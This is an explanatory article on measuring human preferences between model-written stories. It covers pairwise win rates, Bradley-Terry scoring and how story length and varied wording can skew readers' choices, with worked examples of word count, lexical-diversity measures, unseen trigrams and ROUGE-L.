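# Testing whether length and varied wording explain human preferences between model-written stories

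## What a pairwise story comparison measures and how length can distort it

To measure writing quality with a pairwise comparison, an evaluator gives the same prompt (a premise, an outline, the story so far) to two story-writing systems and asks a reader, usually called an annotator, which result is better. Some evaluators also allow "no preference" as an answer. The evaluator then adds up the choices from many annotators across many prompts and reports which system they preferred more often. Researchers who study fiction written by language models, the programs behind chatbots, rely heavily on this method because fiction has no correct answer to check against, and most people find it easier to choose between two texts than to give one text a mark out of ten.

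There is some evidence that people judge quality more accurately when they compare texts in pairs than when they score each one. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked practising lawyers to judge legal drafts that a language model had written at three intended levels of quality. Lawyers who compared drafts in pairs picked the intended better one 66.9% of the time. Lawyers who scored drafts against an expert checklist put them in the right order only 54.2% of the time, and took more than twice as long. But the intended better draft was also the longer one in 99.3% of the pairs, so a lawyer could have picked it almost every time by choosing the longer draft. Story evaluations run the same risk, because a reader's choice doesn't show whether they preferred a story for its characters, its length or its range of vocabulary.

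### From choices to a score

The simplest summary is the win rate, the share of comparisons a system wins, but it is ambiguous unless the evaluator explains how ties are counted. *Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation* (Gurung and Lapata, 2025) compares systems that write the next chapter of a novel. In one of its comparisons, the overall preferences work out to 13 wins, 4 losses and 3 ties. The win rate is 65% if ties stay in the total, 76.5% if they are dropped, and 72.5% if each counts as half a win. On plot, the same comparison gives 45% with ties in the total and 52.9% without, so the system won more often than it lost even though the 45% alone suggests otherwise.

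When there are more than two systems, evaluators usually fit a Bradley-Terry model, which turns all the pairwise results into one strength score per system. If θ_A and θ_B are the strengths of systems A and B, then

P(A beats B) = exp(θ_A) / (exp(θ_A) + exp(θ_B))

Fitting the model finds the strengths that make the observed choices most probable. Only differences between strengths matter, because adding the same number to every θ changes no prediction, so evaluators fix the scale by a convention such as making the strengths sum to zero. With two systems, the model only re-expresses the win rate without ties, so 76.5% becomes a difference of about 1.18. The model is more useful with many systems, where results for A against B and B against C also inform the estimate for A against C. Leaderboards often stretch the scale so that a gap of 400 points means tenfold odds of winning. On that scale,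 a system with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of votes, the figure *RSI Arena* (2026) gives for its own ratings.

If each system has a single strength score, no set of scores can reproduce a cycle in which readers prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) warns that fitting the model to such results can distort the ranking. The formula also doesn't allow for ties, so evaluators commonly drop them or split each one into half a win and half a loss. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) describes two older extensions, by Rao and Kupper and by Davidson, that add a parameter for ties and make them more likely as the two strengths get closer.

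Papers often report how much several annotators agree using Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 0 means chance-level agreement, and 1 means perfect agreement. Gurung and Lapata found 0.21 for overall preference and 0.06 for use of language. A high kappa would not rule out length effects, because annotators who always picked the longer story would agree perfectly.

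### Three questions about length

If system A beats system B, someone may object that A won only because its stories were longer. That objection combines three questions that need different evidence.

- **Do annotators favour longer text?** This is a fact about readers. To answer it, the evaluator has to look inside the pairs and see whether the longer story tends to win.
- **Do the systems differ in length?** This is a fact about the systems, and a word count answers it without any readers at all.
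- **Does length explain the gap between the systems?** This takes both of the other facts together, and it is the one the objection is really about.

It is easy to confuse whether two systems write stories of different lengths, whether annotators prefer longer stories, and whether length explains why one system won. Finding that two systems write stories of equal length doesn't show whether annotators like long ones. Even if annotators strongly prefer long stories, length may not explain the win, since the winner may have written the shorter story as often as the longer one.

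A line of arithmetic connects the three. Yang and colleagues used a special case of it in an experiment that reversed which draft was longer. For any mix of pairs it becomes

win rate of A = 50% + Q + L × (share of pairs where A is longer − share where A is shorter)

A tie counts as half a win, so a 50% win rate means the systems are level. L is the number of percentage points a story gains by being the longer of the two, or loses by being the shorter. Q is the effect, in percentage points, of every other difference between A and B on A's win rate. A's win rate is 50% + Q + L when its story is longer, 50% + Q − L when it is shorter, and 50% + Q when the lengths are equal. Averaging these three rates, weighted by how often each case occurs, gives the formula above.

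Take a case where A is somewhat better (Q = 5 points) and annotators have a strong taste for length (L = 15 points):

| A is longer in | A is shorter in | Length adds | Win rate of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of pairs | 0% | +15 points | 70% |
| 70% | 30% | +6 points | 61% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 55% |
| 30% | 70% | −6 points | 49% |

When A's stories are longer exactly as often as they are shorter, the bracket is zero and length adds nothing to the gap, however large L is. If L were 40 points, length would decide many individual pairs, but A's win rate would still be 55%. The last line of the table shows that a preference for longer stories can hide a better system's advantage as well as make a worse system look better.

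The bracket depends only on how often each system's story is the longer one, so comparing average word counts can miss a length effect. If A's story is 50 words longer in 80% of pairs and 200 words shorter in the other 20%, the two systems have the same average length, but the bracket is 0.6 and length adds 9 points to A's win rate in the example above.

This simplified model assumes that being longer helps A as much as being shorter hurts it, and that Q is the same in both kinds of pair. The second assumption fails if, for example, A writes at length only on the prompts that suit it. The model also ignores how much longer the longer text is. That may be less of a problem than it sounds, because Yang and colleagues found no evidence in their original comparisons that a wider word-count gap made lawyers more likely to choose the better draft, which was nearly always the longer one. *Length-Controlled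 AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024), which deals with a benchmark judged by a language model, does account for the size of the gap, but with strongly diminishing returns.

Many public leaderboards use a relative of the same equation, adding a length term to the Bradley-Terry model:

log-odds that A beats B = θ_A − θ_B + γ × (length of A's text − length of B's text)

The coefficient γ corresponds to L, and the difference in strengths to Q. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) fitted a model of this kind, with further terms for formatting and language, to about 127,000 votes on French chatbot answers. They caution that the remaining strength "should not be read as pure skill". The same caution applies to Q, which includes anything a critic would call quality but also whatever the evaluator did not measure, such as a system's habit of opening with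 dialogue.

The win-rate equation cannot separate Q from L if one system's stories are always longer. The bracket is then 1, the win rate is 50% + Q + L, and any split of Q + L fits the data equally well. The Bradley-Terry version can still estimate γ if the length gap varies from pair to pair. But its prediction for stories of equal length is an extrapolation, because annotators never saw such a pair.

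### Why "confound" is a loose word

Evaluation papers tend to call length a confound because it differs between the systems and could itself produce the preference credited to story quality. Statistics uses the term more narrowly. *Confounding and collinearity in regression analysis*, a methods paper, defines a confounder as a variable that is associated with both the supposed cause and the outcome but is not on the causal path between them. Smoking confounds a study of coffee and lung cancer because smokers happen to drink more coffee. A variable on the causal path is called a mediator.

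In a story comparison, the supposed cause is which system wrote the text, and the outcome is the reader's choice. Length is a mediator between them: the system writes long stories, which readers like, and so wins votes partly through length. The literature labels length inconsistently. Dubois and colleagues use both "confounders" and "mediators" for length in a single abstract, and *MedArena* (2026), which collects clinicians' preferences between medical answers, includes response length in its "confounder analysis". A regression can't settle which label is right because, according to *Equivalence of the mediation, confounding and suppression effect* (2000), mediation and confounding are statistically identical and differ only on conceptual grounds.

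If length is a confounder, the evaluator has to adjust for it to avoid a wrong answer, but if it is a mediator, the evaluator has to choose between two legitimate questions. The first is which system's stories readers prefer as the systems actually write them, including any effect of length. The second is which they would prefer if the stories were equally long. Dubois and colleagues ask the second question and estimate the answer by setting the length term in their equation to zero.

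Holding a mediator fixed can also introduce error. *Practical challenges in mediation analysis* warns that sorting cases by a collider, a variable with two separate causes, distorts the comparison. Length can easily be a collider. Suppose A is normally terse and writes as much as B only when it has an unusually rich idea. Keeping only pairs of equal length would then compare A's best ideas with B's ordinary ones.

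A difference in story length can come from a true confounder if its cause is outside the systems being compared. For example, an evaluator might accidentally run system A with a limit of 2,000 words and system B with a limit of 1,000. The settings would then cause the difference, and the comparison would need to be fixed whether or not people consider longer stories better.

### Padding or more story

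Even a correct estimate of L doesn't show whether the effect of length on preference is a bias. Extra words may repeat what the reader already knows, or they may add another scene. Strictly, length bias is only the part of the preference that the content doesn't justify.

Experiments with language models as judges show that length and content can affect preferences separately. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) pasted the same chatbot answer three times in a row and compared the result with a single copy. The tripled answer won less than half the time, but answers that were longer because they were more thorough won more often than the originals. *Judging the Judges* (2026) used two kinds of test pairs. Some paired an answer with a longer version that added no facts, and others paired a complete answer with a shorter, less complete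 one. A judge going only by length would pick the longer text in both kinds of pair. One Claude model came close to picking it only when it was more complete, as a judge going by content would.

Length bias is harder to define for fiction. *One Bias After Another* (2026), a study of models that score answers automatically, used school mathematics, where an answer can be made longer or shorter and stay correct. It could therefore define bias as a difference in score that length causes while correctness stays fixed. A story has no equivalent of correctness to hold fixed, and added text, such as two paragraphs about the weather, can improve it without adding any events.

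So the evaluator has to decide what will count as bias, and should state it before collecting any votes. One defensible rule treats repeated description as padding and new scenes as story. Another gives no credit for anything beyond the length the prompt asked for, such as 800 words. The timing matters because the raw and adjusted results will often differ, and someone choosing between them afterwards can pick the one in which their own system wins. In the French data, adjusting for formatting, length and language together moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places, and comparisons with outside benchmarks did not show that the adjusted ranking matched ability any better than the raw one. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both rankings and stating what the adjustment removes, since it may remove quality along with bias.

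### The same problem with varied wording

Lexical diversity, how varied the vocabulary is within a text, raises the same three questions, and an evaluator can add a second term to the equation, for the share of pairs in which A's story is more varied. It is also a mediator, and the case for counting it as legitimate quality is, if anything, stronger than for length. Gurung and Lapata's annotators had to judge, among other things, whether the language was "varied and rich", so an annotator who preferred varied wording on that question was following instructions. The case is weaker for a story stuffed with rare synonyms, so the evaluator again needs to set a rule in advance.

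Measured word diversity also depends on length. The unique-word share, which is the number of distinct words divided by the total, falls as a text grows because common words repeat. In the French votes, answers with a higher unique-word share had 26.3% lower odds of winning per standard deviation. When Zilinskas and colleagues computed the share inside a moving window of 50 tokens (words or pieces of words), which nearly removes the dependence on length, the association reversed, and more varied answers had 16.8% higher odds of winning.

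## Computing word count, unique words, unseen trigrams and ROUGE-L

Papers that compare story-writing systems often report four surface measures next to the human preferences: word count, unique-word share, unseen trigrams and ROUGE-L. All four are easy to compute, but decisions about how to split and match words can move the results by more than the gap between two systems. A toy example is small enough to check by hand:

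- Source (what the model received): "the old keeper lit the lamp"
- Story (what the model wrote): "the old keeper lit the lamp and the sea went quiet"
- Reference (what a human author wrote from the same source): "the keeper lit the lamp and waited"

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Word count | | 11 |
| Unique-word share | 9 / 11 | 82% |
| Unseen trigrams | 5 / 9 | 56% |
| ROUGE-L precision | 6 / 11 | 0.55 |
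| ROUGE-L recall | 6 / 7 | 0.86 |
| ROUGE-L F1 | 12 / 18 | 0.67 |

Nobody designed this set of measures to explain readers' preferences. ROUGE comes from summarization, where Lin proposed it in *ROUGE* (2004) as an inexpensive way to compare machine-written summaries with human-written ones. By about 2020, story researchers were using vocabulary ratios and counts of repeated trigrams (three-word sequences) to detect models that got stuck repeating text or kept telling the same story. *Content Planning for Neural Story Generation with Aristotelian Rescoring* (2020) is a typical example.

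Huot, Amplayo and colleagues (2024), in *Agents' Room*, combined these measures and added overlap with the prompt. Their system divides the work on a story among several calls to a language model, or "agents", some of which plan while others write. They compared versions of it with simpler systems and human writers on word count, number of paragraphs, the share of sentences opening with an article or a pronoun, the share of unique words, trigram repetition within and between stories, trigram overlap with the prompt, and ROUGE-L. They also used BERTScore, which compares texts through a language model's numerical representations of their words. The systems' BERTScores hardly differed, all falling between 0.807 and 0.817.

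### Word count

Evaluators count words to find out whether one system wrote more than the other. The count depends on how the program splits the text. Splitting only at spaces counts "lamp—and" as one word, while splitting at every punctuation mark counts "didn't" as two. Lengths in tokens are not comparable with lengths in words.

Mistakes about which text to count usually matter more. Models often add a title, an opening like "Here is your story" or a closing note on their choices. It is safest to count exactly what the annotators read. The 2020 content-planning paper cut stories to 250 words before showing them to its judges, so in a study like that the full lengths can't explain the votes.

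A word count rises whether a story adds a scene or repeats a paragraph. It also doesn't show whether the story meets the length requested in the prompt. Some prompts in the Agents' Room test set specify a length, such as 850 to 900 words, and Huot and colleagues found that models writing a whole story in one go generally fell short. For these prompts, the ratio of actual to requested words is also worth reporting, because a reader may rate a story lower if it misses the requested length.

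### Unique-word share

In the example, "the" occurs three times and every other word once, so dividing distinct words by total words gives 9 / 11, or 82%.

The result depends on how the program treats capitals and punctuation, as in the story "The old keeper lit the lamp, and the sea went quiet."

| Treatment | Distinct / total | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Lower case, punctuation removed | 9 / 11 | 82% |
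| Split at spaces, capitals kept | 10 / 11 | 91% |
| Lower case, each punctuation mark a word | 11 / 13 | 85% |

Keeping capitals makes "The" and "the" different words. Counting punctuation raises the share here only because the example has just one comma and one full stop. In a whole story, the same few marks recur hundreds of times and lower the share, especially if it has a lot of dialogue.

Some programs first reduce words to lemmas, their dictionary forms, so that "lit" and "lights" both count as "light". This lowers the share of unique words or leaves it unchanged. It is more useful for studying word choice than for measuring how repetitive the text looks on the page.

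A high share of unique words can come from nonsense, since a random page of the dictionary would score close to 100%. In *Content Planning for Neural Story Generation with Aristotelian Rescoring*, two older systems had vocabulary ratios of 6.6 and 2.3, against 1.4 to 1.5 for the other three, so they would have looked best on this measure. Human judges gave those two extremely low ratings because their stories sometimes became nonsense.

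### Why the share falls as a story grows

Suppose the example story continues with "and the keeper sat by the lamp". That adds seven words, but only "sat" and "by" are new, so the share of unique words drops from 82% to 61% (11 of 18). The share drops because common words repeat, not because the author's vocabulary has become poorer.

Heaps' law describes this pattern. In a text of n words, the number of distinct words V is roughly

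V = K × n^β, with β between 0 and 1

and dividing by n gives

unique-word share = K × n^(β − 1)

Because β is below 1, the exponent is negative and the share falls with length. If β is 0.75, doubling the length multiplies the share by about 0.84. An author's share would fall from 45% after 1,000 words to about 38% after 2,000, with no change in writing habits.

The share of unique words falls as stories get longer, by enough to matter in real comparisons. In Agents' Room, a system that wrote each story in one call averaged 1,207 words and 44.6% unique words, while a version with several writing agents averaged 3,278 words and 35.0%. Heaps' law with β at about 0.76 would produce that whole drop. Length alone could therefore explain the difference, so the raw shares can't show that the longer stories had poorer vocabularies. The fit doesn't prove that the vocabularies were equally rich either,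 because β was chosen to match these two figures.

The human writers' share is easier to interpret. It was 50.4%, even though their stories averaged 1,439 words, longer than the plain system's. The extra length should have lowered their share, so it can't explain why the share was higher than the plain system's. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024), which compares many such measures on news summaries, uses the same reasoning when it singles out model summaries that are shorter than human ones yet less diverse. When the longer text is less varied, as it usually is, the difference is hard to interpret.

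### Measures less sensitive to length

Three common alternatives avoid dividing by the full length of the story.

The moving-average type-token ratio (MATTR) uses a window of fixed size, often 50 words. The program computes the unique-word share for words 1 to 50, then for words 2 to 51, and so on to the end, and averages the results. With a window of 5, the example story has seven windows, containing 4, 5, 5, 4, 4, 5 and 5 distinct words. The average share is 32/35, or 0.91. A correction of this kind reversed the link between varied wording and winning in the French chatbot votes.

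MTLD, the measure of textual lexical diversity, is the average number of words in a text before its share of unique words falls to a set level, usually 0.72. The program reads from the start and updates the share after each word. Whenever the share falls to 0.72, it counts one stretch and starts again from the next word. Words left over at the end count as a partial stretch of (1 − their share) / (1 − 0.72). The program divides the total number of words by the number of stretches, repeats the process from the end of the text backwards, and averages the two results. In the example, the share never falls to 0.72 and finishes at 0.818, which makes 0.65 of a stretch. MTLD is therefore 11 / 0.65, or about 17, in both directions. Eleven words are far too few for a reliable value, and even 100 is rather short.

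HD-D, named after the hypergeometric distribution, is the share of distinct words to expect in a random handful of 42 words from the story. For each distinct word, the program works out the probability that the handful contains it at least once, then adds up these probabilities and divides by 42:

HD-D = (1/42) × Σ [1 − C(N − f, 42) / C(N, 42)]

Here N is the story's length in words, f is the number of times the word occurs, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With a sample of 5 words instead of 42, the example gives 0.88 for "the" and 0.45 for each of the eight other words. The sum is about 4.5, and dividing it by 5 gives 0.90.

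*Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* provides a useful test of MATTR and HD-D by scoring both whole news articles, which average 452 words, and their first three sentences, which average 76. MATTR was 0.837 for the whole articles and 0.856 for the openings, while HD-D was 0.896 and 0.892 respectively. Both measures hardly changed despite the sixfold difference in length. However, the paper found that measures of this kind correlated strongly with length across its full set of human and model texts. This may be because the models that wrote more also repeated themselves more, an effect that correcting for length should not remove.

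A story that tells the same scene twice, ten pages apart, can still score well on MATTR, MTLD and HD-D. Repeating the whole example story halves the unique-word share to 41%, but MATTR with a window of 5 rises from 0.91 to 0.92. MATTR can't detect repetitions further apart than its window. MTLD and HD-D do little better on long texts, because a second copy leaves the mix of words unchanged.

Trigram repetition within the story does catch this, but papers need to define it exactly. The content-planning paper describes it as the proportion of a story's trigrams that are repeated. The doubled example has 20 trigrams, of which 11 are distinct and 9 of those occur twice, so the proportion could be 45% (9 second occurrences out of 20), 82% (9 of the 11 distinct trigrams) or 90% (18 of the 20, counting both occurrences of each repeated trigram).

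Another option is to cut every text to the same length before measuring it. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* tried this with the compression ratio, which is a text's size divided by its size after gzip compression. Repetitive text compresses well, so a high ratio means low diversity. Whole articles scored 2.615 and their openings 2.369, which made the articles look more repetitive. After the researchers cut all texts for each input to the length of the shortest, the scores were 2.268 and 2.274, so the apparent difference had come from length.

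But cutting discards the later part of long stories, where a model may be most likely to repeat itself. Also, if someone later adds a system with shorter stories, they have to cut and score all the others again, which requires the original texts.

### Unseen trigrams

unseen trigrams = story trigrams that do not occur in the source / all story trigrams

Evaluators use this share to detect copying and sometimes, more ambitiously, as a sign of originality. The example story has nine trigrams. Four of them, from "the old keeper" to "lit the lamp", also occur in the source, so five (56%) are unseen. Huot and colleagues instead report the share of trigrams that overlaps with the prompt.

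Punctuation can make copied text count as unseen. If the program splits only at spaces, "lit the lamp," in the story doesn't match "lit the lamp." in the source, and the share of unseen trigrams rises to 67%. Comparing lemmas can lower the share, because "lights the lamp" would then match "lit the lamp".

The choice of source text usually matters most. If the model had also received a note with the words "the sea went quiet", two more trigrams would count as seen and the share of unseen trigrams would fall to 33%. A model asked for the next chapter of a novel may receive character sheets, a plot summary and the whole previous chapter. Researchers should report which of these they searched and search the same material for every system.

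A longer source also contains more stock phrases, such as "out of the", that any story might use. The prompts in Agents' Room averaged 113 tokens, and the overlap was at most 0.36%, so more than 99% of trigrams were unseen for every system. In Gurung and Lapata's next-chapter study, where the models received thousands of words, about 77% of trigrams were unseen for most systems. The lower percentage is not evidence that the chapters were less original.

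Story length affects this measure as well. A prompt of 113 words has only 111 trigrams to copy, so the share of copied trigrams shrinks as the story gets longer. Huot and colleagues concluded that their Agents' Room systems copied the prompt least, at a rate close to that of human writers. The average lengths and overlaps suggest something more complicated:

| Writer | Words | Overlap with prompt | Approximate trigrams shared |
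|---|---|---|---|
| Plain system, one call | 1,207 | 0.34% | 4 |
| Writing agents, no planning | 3,278 | 0.22% | 7 |
| Humans | 1,439 | 0.20% | 3 |

The version with writing agents had a lower rate of trigram overlap with the prompt than the plain system but shared more trigrams with it in total. The same holds for all four versions with writing agents. Multiplying the averages, which is only approximate, gives about 6 or 7 shared trigrams for these versions and 3 or 4 for the systems without any agents. Reporting the count alongside the rate would show whether a system copies less or just writes more.

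Trigram matching also fails to detect paraphrase. "The aged keeper kindled the lamp" means the same as the source but scores 100% unseen. The same words in scrambled order would also score at or near 100%, which is one reason to doubt that the measure tracks creativity.

### ROUGE-L

ROUGE-L compares a text with a reference through their longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest series of words that occurs in both in the same order, with gaps allowed. For the example story and its reference, it is "the keeper lit the lamp and", six words long. "Old" in the story is simply skipped. If the story has n words and the reference m,

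precision = LCS / n

recall = LCS / m

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × LCS / (n + m)

Word order affects ROUGE-L because the words in the common subsequence must appear in the same order in both texts. Lin used the reference "police killed the gunman". "Police kill the gunman" scores 0.75, and "the gunman kill police" scores 0.5. But "the gunman police killed" also scores 0.5, even though all four words match, because only one of "the gunman" and "police killed" can count. A story with the same scenes in a different order scores lower for the same reason.

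Lin's formula uses a weight to balance precision and recall, and F1 weights them equally. The summarization contests that first used ROUGE set the weight so high that only recall counted. A score labeled only "ROUGE-L" in a paper could therefore be any of the three numbers in the first table (0.55, 0.86 or 0.67).

There are other settings, and most papers don't report them. Grusky (2023), in *Rogue Scores*, reviewed 2,834 papers that used ROUGE and found that only 5% listed their settings. He then scored one fixed set of news summaries in different ways, which changed ROUGE-L as follows on a scale of 0 to 100:

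| Change of setting | Effect on ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| Reduce words to their stems | +1.31 |
| Remove common words | −0.99 |
| Split sentences at every full stop | −3.44 |
| Do not split into sentences | −11.17 |
| Report recall instead of F1 | +9.92 |

The top five models on that task differed by an average of 0.53 points, so nearly any of these choices could have changed their order.

Sentence splitting has such a large effect because there are two versions of ROUGE-L. One treats each text as one sequence of words. The other compares each sentence of the reference with every sentence of the candidate and credits every word that belongs to any of the matches. In Google Research's widely used *ROUGE score* package, rougeL ignores line breaks and treats the text as one sequence, while rougeLsum treats line breaks as sentence boundaries. Grusky found that, without stemming, the package's rougeL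 disagreed with the original ROUGE program on 97% of summaries, while its rougeLsum disagreed on none.

The sentence-by-sentence version doesn't penalise a story for putting its scenes in a different order from the reference. But a long story gives each reference sentence more chances to match, which raises recall. Neither version is obviously right for fiction, so a study should name the package, function and settings it uses, and use the same ones for every system.

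Researchers also have to say which text they used as the reference. Some evaluators compute ROUGE-L against the source to measure copying. In the example, the story also shares six words in order with the source, so the precision is 0.55 with either reference. That number indicates resemblance to another author if the reference is the human text, but reuse of the prompt if it is the source.

### How length moves ROUGE-L

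Adding words to a story can't shorten its longest common subsequence with the reference, because the old match is still there. Recall therefore rises or stays level as a story grows. Precision usually falls, because each new word adds to the denominator and only some of them match. Cutting the example story to its first six words, or extending it with "and the keeper waited", shows both effects:

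| Version of the story | Words | LCS | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the old keeper lit the lamp" | 6 | 5 | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Original | 11 | 6 | 0.55 | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| With "and the keeper waited" | 15 | 7 | 0.47 | 1.00 | 0.64 |

The longest version would rank first on recall alone, and the shortest on precision alone. F1 doesn't solve the problem, because here it is highest for the six-word version, which is a word-for-word copy of the source.

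The lengths of the two texts also limit F1. The subsequence can't be longer than the shorter text, so F1 can't exceed twice the shorter length divided by the sum of the two lengths. Against a human story of 1,439 words, a 1,207-word story could reach at most 0.91, and a 3,278-word story could reach only 0.61 even if it contained the human story in full.

The ROUGE-L results in Agents' Room look very much like a length effect. Ranking the twelve systems by how close their average length is to the human writers' 1,439 words gives the same order as ranking them by ROUGE-L, except for two swaps between neighbours. Systems averaging 1,090 to 1,207 words scored between 20.4 and 20.7, those averaging 856 to 965 scored between 19.2 and 19.6, and those above 3,000 scored between 17.3 and 17.6. Huot and colleagues say the simpler systems score higher because they deviate least from the human stories.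 Those systems may also have been closer in content, but we can't tell from these scores. In a table that already has a column for word count, ROUGE-L may add little new information.

### Why overlap with a reference is weak evidence about a story

Comparing a summary with a reference makes sense because both have to cover the same article. Lin tested ROUGE on machine-written summaries of about 10 to 400 words, comparing its scores with human judgments of how much of the reference's content each summary covered. Even for summaries, replacing one human reference with another can change which model scores higher.

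A story prompt doesn't fix the content in this way. After the keeper lights the lamp, the keeper may wait, the sea may go quiet, or a ship may appear. A good story gets no credit for events that differ from those in the reference. Long stories also share many words by chance. The subsequence can include "the", "and" and "she" from anywhere in both texts, so two stories may score 20 out of 100 without sharing a single event.

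Annotators in Agents' Room preferred the versions with writing agents to the plain systems, even though the writing-agent versions had the four lowest of the twelve ROUGE-L scores. Huot and colleagues caution that measures based on matching words correlate poorly with human judgments of stories.

ROUGE-L has a more basic problem as a check for bias in preferences, because annotators who compare two model-written stories don't normally see the reference and so can't be favouring a story for resembling it. ROUGE-L can at most stand in for something they do notice, such as length or repeated wording.

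### Variety within one story and across many

Unique-word share, MATTR, MTLD, HD-D and trigram repetition within a story all measure variety within a single text. A system can score well on all of them and still give every heroine the same name and end every story at the same lighthouse. Detecting this requires comparing the system's stories with one another.

In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, Thennal and Hatzel (2026) showed annotators a story and asked which of two others had the more similar narrative. When the first story came from a model, annotators chose another model's story over a human's 91% of the time. Even when the first story was by a human, they chose a model's story over another human's 73% of the time, though that figure rests on only 11 sets of stories. Thennal and Hatzel then compared far more stories automatically and found the same pattern.

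An annotator who sees one story from each system can't notice this sameness, so it can't explain that annotator's choice. It could affect someone who judges twenty pairs in a row and grows tired of seeing the lighthouse again. The measures within each story are therefore the relevant ones for checking pairwise preferences, and variety across stories is a separate property of the system.

Papers don't always make clear which kind they report. The content-planning paper reports its vocabulary ratio as a measure of diversity, with values from 1.4 to 6.6. If these are percentages, they must come from pooling many stories, because a 250-word story at 1.5% would contain only four different words. Agents' Room reports shares between 34% and 50% for single stories. A pooled ratio falls as the stories get longer or more numerous, so it is only comparable between systems with the same number of stories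 and the same story length.

*Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* recommends measuring variety across outputs with four scores that don't largely duplicate one another: the compression ratio of all outputs joined, the same ratio computed on parts of speech instead of words, the repetition of four-word sequences across outputs, and Self-BLEU, which measures how much each output overlaps with the others. It also recommends reporting text length beside all four, and treats scores from texts of different lengths as not meaningfully comparable.

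It also gives an example where length isn't a problem. People wrote short pieces alone, with the language model GPT-3, or with a later version of it, and the pieces averaged 375, 372 and 370 words respectively. The compression ratios were 2.90, 2.94 and 3.06. By this measure and the other scores, people working alone produced the most varied set.

The compression ratio relies on gzip, which looks back only 32 kilobytes for repeated text, or somewhat over 5,000 English words. With longer stories, such as those of 1,400 words, gzip can match each one only against the three or four before it, so the order in which the evaluator joins the stories can change the ratio.

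## What is known about readers' taste for longer and more varied stories

An evaluator who knows how often one system's stories are longer still needs to estimate L, the number of percentage points a story gains by being the longer of two. A small study can't estimate L well, because with 50 pairs the share won by the longer story has a standard error of about 7 points, as large as some of the effects researchers have found. Results from other studies are therefore a useful starting point. Most suggest that readers tend to prefer longer text, by roughly 6 to 18 points, although few of these studies compared pairs of model-written stories. Readers' taste for varied wording is less clear, partly because researchers have measured several different things and called them all variety.

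### Upvoted stories on Reddit

The largest body of evidence comes from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where one member posts an idea and others reply with stories, which readers can upvote. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) paired human-written stories that answered the same prompt and counted the one with more upvotes as preferred. It used these pairs to train and test reward models, which are meant to score texts as human readers would.

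Upvotes are noisy, so the researchers dropped stories with fewer than 10 upvotes, under 50 words, or over 2,048 tokens (roughly 1,500 words). They kept a pair only if the upvotes differed by at least 25% and the more popular story was posted later. Earlier stories have more time to collect votes, so a later story with more upvotes probably got them because readers preferred it.

In the remaining pairs, readers preferred the longer story 65.25% of the time. If length were unrelated to the stories' other qualities, L would be about 15 points.

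Fein and colleagues removed the imbalance by discarding pairs. They sorted the pairs into 100 groups by how much longer or shorter the preferred story was, then pruned them until each difference was about as common in one direction as in the other. For example, if the preferred story was about 200 words longer in 300 pairs and about 200 words shorter in 160, they would discard 140 of the 300. The data still contain stories of many lengths, but someone who always picks the longer story is now right only half the time. Because the longer story was originally preferred in 65.25% of pairs, balancing removes at least 30.5% of them. The final collection has 2,480 pairs for testing, with stories averaging 550 words, and 43,827 for training.

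The researchers also trained a small reward model on 1.03 million pairs that were matched on posting time and upvotes but not pruned for length. When tested on the balanced pairs, it stopped improving at 70% accuracy and strongly preferred the longer story in most cases. The same model did better when trained on the pruned data, which had less than a twentieth as many pairs. The length imbalance is the obvious explanation for the model's preference for long stories, but it may not account for all of the lost accuracy, because the larger set also seems to have lacked the 10-upvote minimum.

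### What carries over to model-written stories

The 65.25% probably overstates how much length would matter in a comparison between two models, partly because human authors choose how much to write. Someone with a good idea may keep going, while someone who is bored may stop after two paragraphs. The longer story would then often be better for reasons unrelated to its length. A model's output length depends more on its training, its instructions and any output limit, so a long story from a model is weaker evidence of a good idea.

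Keeping only pairs in which the later story won may also have raised the 65.25% figure. Longer stories take longer to write, so they may tend to be posted later. If so, this rule would produce a surplus of long winners even if voters were indifferent to length. Fein and colleagues had a good reason for the rule, but it makes the figure a less direct measure of readers' taste.

Reddit readers can also leave without voting if they find a long story tedious, so its upvotes come from people who liked it enough to keep reading. Paid annotators have to read both stories to the end and may judge the longer one more harshly if it bored them.

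Fein and colleagues provide some direct evidence on how well Reddit preferences predict choices between model-written stories. They had two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and used their best reward model to pick the best and worst of each 64. Between 10 and 13 crowd workers then judged each pair. The workers agreed with the reward model 56.4% of the time, a small margin given that it had ranked the two stories first and last out of 64. The same reward model was close to chance on several outside tests of writing preference that consist largely of model-written text, including 53.75% on votes from a public chatbot leaderboard. Because its training data were balanced for length, these results concern Reddit taste in general, but they still suggest caution in applying any single Reddit figure to model-written fiction.

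The content of the extra words matters too. Fein and colleagues used a small neural network to find recurring differences between preferred and rejected stories in the balanced pairs, and a language model to describe them. A simple model using these differences predicted the preferred story in 61.2% of new pairs. Detailed accounts of the protagonist's inner thoughts predicted that a story would be preferred, while extended world-building predicted that it would be rejected, though both add length. A model whose stories are long because they explain the history of an invented kingdom might therefore gain nothing from the length, or do worse because of it.

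### Lay ratings of human and AI stories

A smaller effect appears in *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which does include AI-written stories. Each story went through six stages: a plan, a draft, and two rounds of review and revision. People did every stage for some stories, and a language model did every stage for others. For the rest, people took one role and the model did everything else. The study produced 427 stories, counting drafts and revisions separately.

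Li and colleagues recruited 227 people with no special expertise to rate the creativity of these stories on a seven-point scale. Each story had four raters, who didn't know whether a model had written it. Creativity had a rank correlation of 0.178 with word count, where 0 would mean no relationship and 1 would mean that ranking the stories by creativity and by length gave the same order.

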